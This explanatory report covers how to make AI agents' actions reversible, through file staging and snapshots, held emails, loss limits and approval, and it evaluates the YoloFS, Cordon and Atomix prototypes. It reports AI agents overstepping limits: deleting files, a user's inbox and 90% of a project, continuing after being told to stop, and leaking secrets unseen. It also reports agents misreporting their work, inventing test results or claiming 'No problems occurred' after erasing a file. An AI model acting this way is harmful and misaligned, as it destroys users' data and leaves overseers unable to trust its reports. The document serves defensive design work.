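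Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent loss, 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups, and 31% described an easy recovery. These percentages probably overstate how often damage is permanent, because someone who restores a file in ten seconds is unlikely to post about it. The reports also can't show how often agents damage files, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

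### A filesystem that keeps changes reversible

The researchers responded by building YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of a computer's software that stores and retrieves files) designed for agents. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS writes any changes to a separate area and leaves the real files alone, though the agent sees the changed versions.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot, which is a saved state that the agent can return to, and lists the files that changed.
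3. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. If a command tries to open a protected file, such as one containing a password, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. If nobody answers in time, it refuses.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly did damage. In one, a program that was supposed to check the code for errors also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. Nobody had told it to look for anything suspicious, and the list of changed files seems to have been enough for it to notice the damage.

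In the other three projects, Claude Code accepted the damage as a normal part of the task. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which Claude judged to be ordinary behaviour. The real files were still safe because YoloFS was holding the changes for the user to review. But no users took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a person would have spotted the problem. The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code each, and a missing folder is harder to notice in a longer list of changes.

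On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, down from 0.9. YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing large files took about as long as usual, and accepting a set of more than 100,000 changed files added 3.5 seconds.

So for files, an agent can often act first and let the user check later. This is close to the opposite of per-action approval, and the user judges actual results instead of commands. YoloFS wouldn't have saved Yue's inbox, though, because her email was on a remote service and YoloFS protects only files on the computer.

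### Snapshots and staging

YoloFS combines snapshots and staging, which can also work separately. With snapshots alone, the agent changes the original data directly, and the user can later restore an earlier state. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the original data until someone accepts them.

Snapshots can undo an agent's mistakes quickly. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a research prototype rolled back five kinds of failed agent task in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume properly afterwards in all 15 checks. But a snapshot restores only what it covers. Git, the tool programmers most often use to keep old versions, skips files that the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the folder where Git keeps its history. Restoring a whole disk may undo too much, erasing work the user did after the snapshot was taken.

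Restoring a snapshot also can't undo effects outside the computer. If the Lisbon agent emails the itinerary and then crashes, restoring its earlier state erases the agent's record of sending the email, but the colleagues still have it. The agent may then send it again.

Staging avoids this by delaying both kinds of change. Cordon keeps file changes in a private copy and outgoing messages in a queue, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and prepares to post the summary in a chat channel. Each step looks fine on its own, as in the earlier case of the passport number in the itinerary. Cordon can block the post because it tracks where the summary came from.

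Cordon blocked the harmful effect in all 45 test tasks that would have broken a rule without intervention. Versions of existing safeguards blocked 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the damage. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of multi-step failure that Cordon is meant to catch, which makes the result less decisive. Staging also fails if a tool bypasses it. Cordon either refuses tools whose effects it can't track, which makes the agent less useful, or records them as outside its protection, which makes the agent less safe.

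### Holding an email, cancelling a hotel

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats actions differently depending on how they can be undone. In an example similar to the Lisbon trip, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations at once, since it can cancel them later, but holds the email until the whole task has succeeded. If the car booking fails, it cancels the hotel, then the flight, and discards the email.

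The researchers tested how often emails were sent from tasks that the software later abandoned, for example because a tool failed or timed out. For each method, there were 500 cases in which an email could have been wrongly sent.

| How the software handled the email | Emails wrongly sent |
| --- | --- |
| Held it until the task succeeded (Atomix) | 0 |
| Restored an earlier state and tried again | 200 |
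| Sent it at once and tried to compensate afterwards | 400 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it should have sent. Holding an email therefore works very well against this sort of failure. But the test counted an email as wrongly sent only if its task failed. Atomix doesn't check what an email says, so if the agent successfully books the wrong flight, Atomix will send three colleagues the wrong itinerary. Someone has to read the email while it is being held to catch that mistake.

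The software leaked 60% of the emails when it had the wrong label and none when it had the right one. Describing each tool to Atomix takes only about 17 lines of code, but a mistake in those lines removes the protection without any visible sign.

Cancelling the hotel is a compensating action, meaning a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The user may have to pay a cancellation fee, the hotel still knows about the booking, and the cancellation can fail. Mohammadi and colleagues record such remaining effects so that a person can deal with them.

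On simulated customer-service tasks in which 30% of the agent's tool calls hit a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks with nothing left to clean up. Restoring a snapshot and retrying did almost as well, with 16, while compensation alone and the other methods managed between 0% and 7%. Snapshots were much worse than Atomix, though, at keeping bad emails from going out. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, so these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary booking would go wrong.

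Compensation can also cost money before anything goes wrong, because refundable bookings are usually more expensive. For example, a flexible ticket might cost $40 extra, while a mistake on the cheaper ticket would lose the full $500. If the traveller always notices mistakes in time, the flexible ticket is worth buying only if the agent gets more than 8% of bookings wrong ($40 ÷ $500). If they notice half the time, the threshold is 16%. With a fairly reliable agent, checking the cheaper ticket before payment is better value than paying extra for the right to cancel.

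### Limits on the damage

A loss limit caps how much damage an agent can do before it has to stop, but doesn't undo that damage. Cordon, for example, cancels a task if it would delete more than a set number of files, even if the agent has permission to delete each one.

If an agent deletes r emails a minute and the user needs t minutes to notice and stop it, the user loses r × t emails. If the agent can delete at most K emails, the user loses r × t or K, whichever is smaller. At 60 emails a minute, a user who needs five minutes loses 300 emails. With a limit of 20, the user loses at most 20, however long they take to stop the agent.

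The limit has to apply to the total. In Yue's screenshot, the agent searched for at most 20 emails at a time and planned to keep looping, so a limit of 20 deletions per command might never have stopped it. A spending rule of "no more than $200 a night" has the same weakness, because it allows ten hotel bookings for the same night. A prepaid card with $1,500 on it caps the total, and the card company enforces that cap even if the agent forgets it.

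Access limits also protect secrets. An agent that can't open a passport scan can't attach it to an email. Limiting access is the only dependable way to protect information, because a disclosure can't be undone once someone has read it.

Users tend to switch off limits that are too tight. In one of the 290 reports, a user of the programming agent Cursor disabled its deletion protection so it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A limit that the user could raise for one task, and that reset afterward, would probably have prevented this.

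### Which actions can be undone?

Mohammadi and colleagues divide actions into four types: those that software can reverse, those it can reverse at a cost, those it can hold back, and irreversible ones it must hold until it is certain that they should go ahead. The table below applies the same idea to common tasks.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What helps most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing or renaming a file | Yes, if an earlier version exists | Snapshots |
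| Deleting a file or an email | Yes, until someone empties the bin or the backup expires | Staging and a limit on deletions |
| Booking a refundable hotel | Yes, before the deadline and perhaps for a fee | A reminder before the deadline |
| Buying a non-refundable ticket | Only if the seller agrees | Approval before payment |
| Transferring money | Only if the bank or the recipient returns it | Approval and a spending limit |
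| Sending an email | No, once someone has read it | Holding it for review |
| Revealing a password | No, but changing the password limits further harm | Blocking access to it |
| Revealing a medical record | No | Blocking access to it |

Whether an action can be undone depends on more than its type. Deleting a photo is permanent only if there is no backup. The agent in Yue's screenshot referred to trashing messages, and email services often keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to restore many of them. She doesn't mention in the quoted posts whether she did. Designers can therefore move an action up this table, for example by making "delete" move items to a folder that empties after 30 days.

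They can't do that for disclosure. A user can change a leaked password, which makes the old one useless, but a colleague who has read a diagnosis will still know it.

### Noticing, stopping and paying

A system is recoverable only if someone notices a mistake and stops it while undoing it is still practical. The agent often won't notice. Among those of the 290 reports that showed how the agent reacted, 68% described it carrying on as though nothing had happened, and another 11% described it giving a false account, such as inventing test results. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

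Users did better in these reports, with 83% noticing the problem at once, 10% later and 8% not at all (figures are rounded). But people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the true share of late or missed discoveries is surely higher. Most of the unnoticed cases came from security researchers who showed that an agent could leak a secret without its owner seeing any sign of it. Someone other than the user may well have to notice such a leak.

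An action should stay reversible long enough for people to notice a mistake. A 30-second delay before sending an email helps someone watching the screen, but not the engineer mentioned earlier, whose agent worked overnight. His agent could work in a staging area and hold any emails until he reviewed them in the morning. An urgent message can't wait that long, so he would have to approve it in advance or accept the risk.

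Yue noticed almost immediately, but that didn't help much because from her phone she could only send the agent more instructions, which it didn't follow. A stop button should cut off the agent's access to its tools directly, without going through the model, and it should work from wherever the user receives the agent's messages.

Someone has to bear whatever loss remains. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) asks whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation was responsible for the deletion of Yue's inbox, and leaves the question open. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who worries that companies will blame the algorithm and wants an audit of what each agent did. Cordon's records would help with such an audit, since they show which messages left the system, who approved them and what information they came from.

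None of the three prototypes includes a rule for who pays for a mistake. If the Lisbon agent cancels a hotel booking and the hotel charges a fee, the fee goes on the traveller's card unless someone has agreed otherwise. In the file reports, users mostly lost time. Most respondents to the Global Dialogues survey would probably expect the company to pay. There is a practical argument for that when the agent ignored an instruction or bypassed a limit, because the company can fix the fault and the user can't. The argument is weaker if the user approved a clear request. If the request left out important information, the approval is poor evidence that the user accepted the risk, and the company shouldn't be able to use it to make the user pay.
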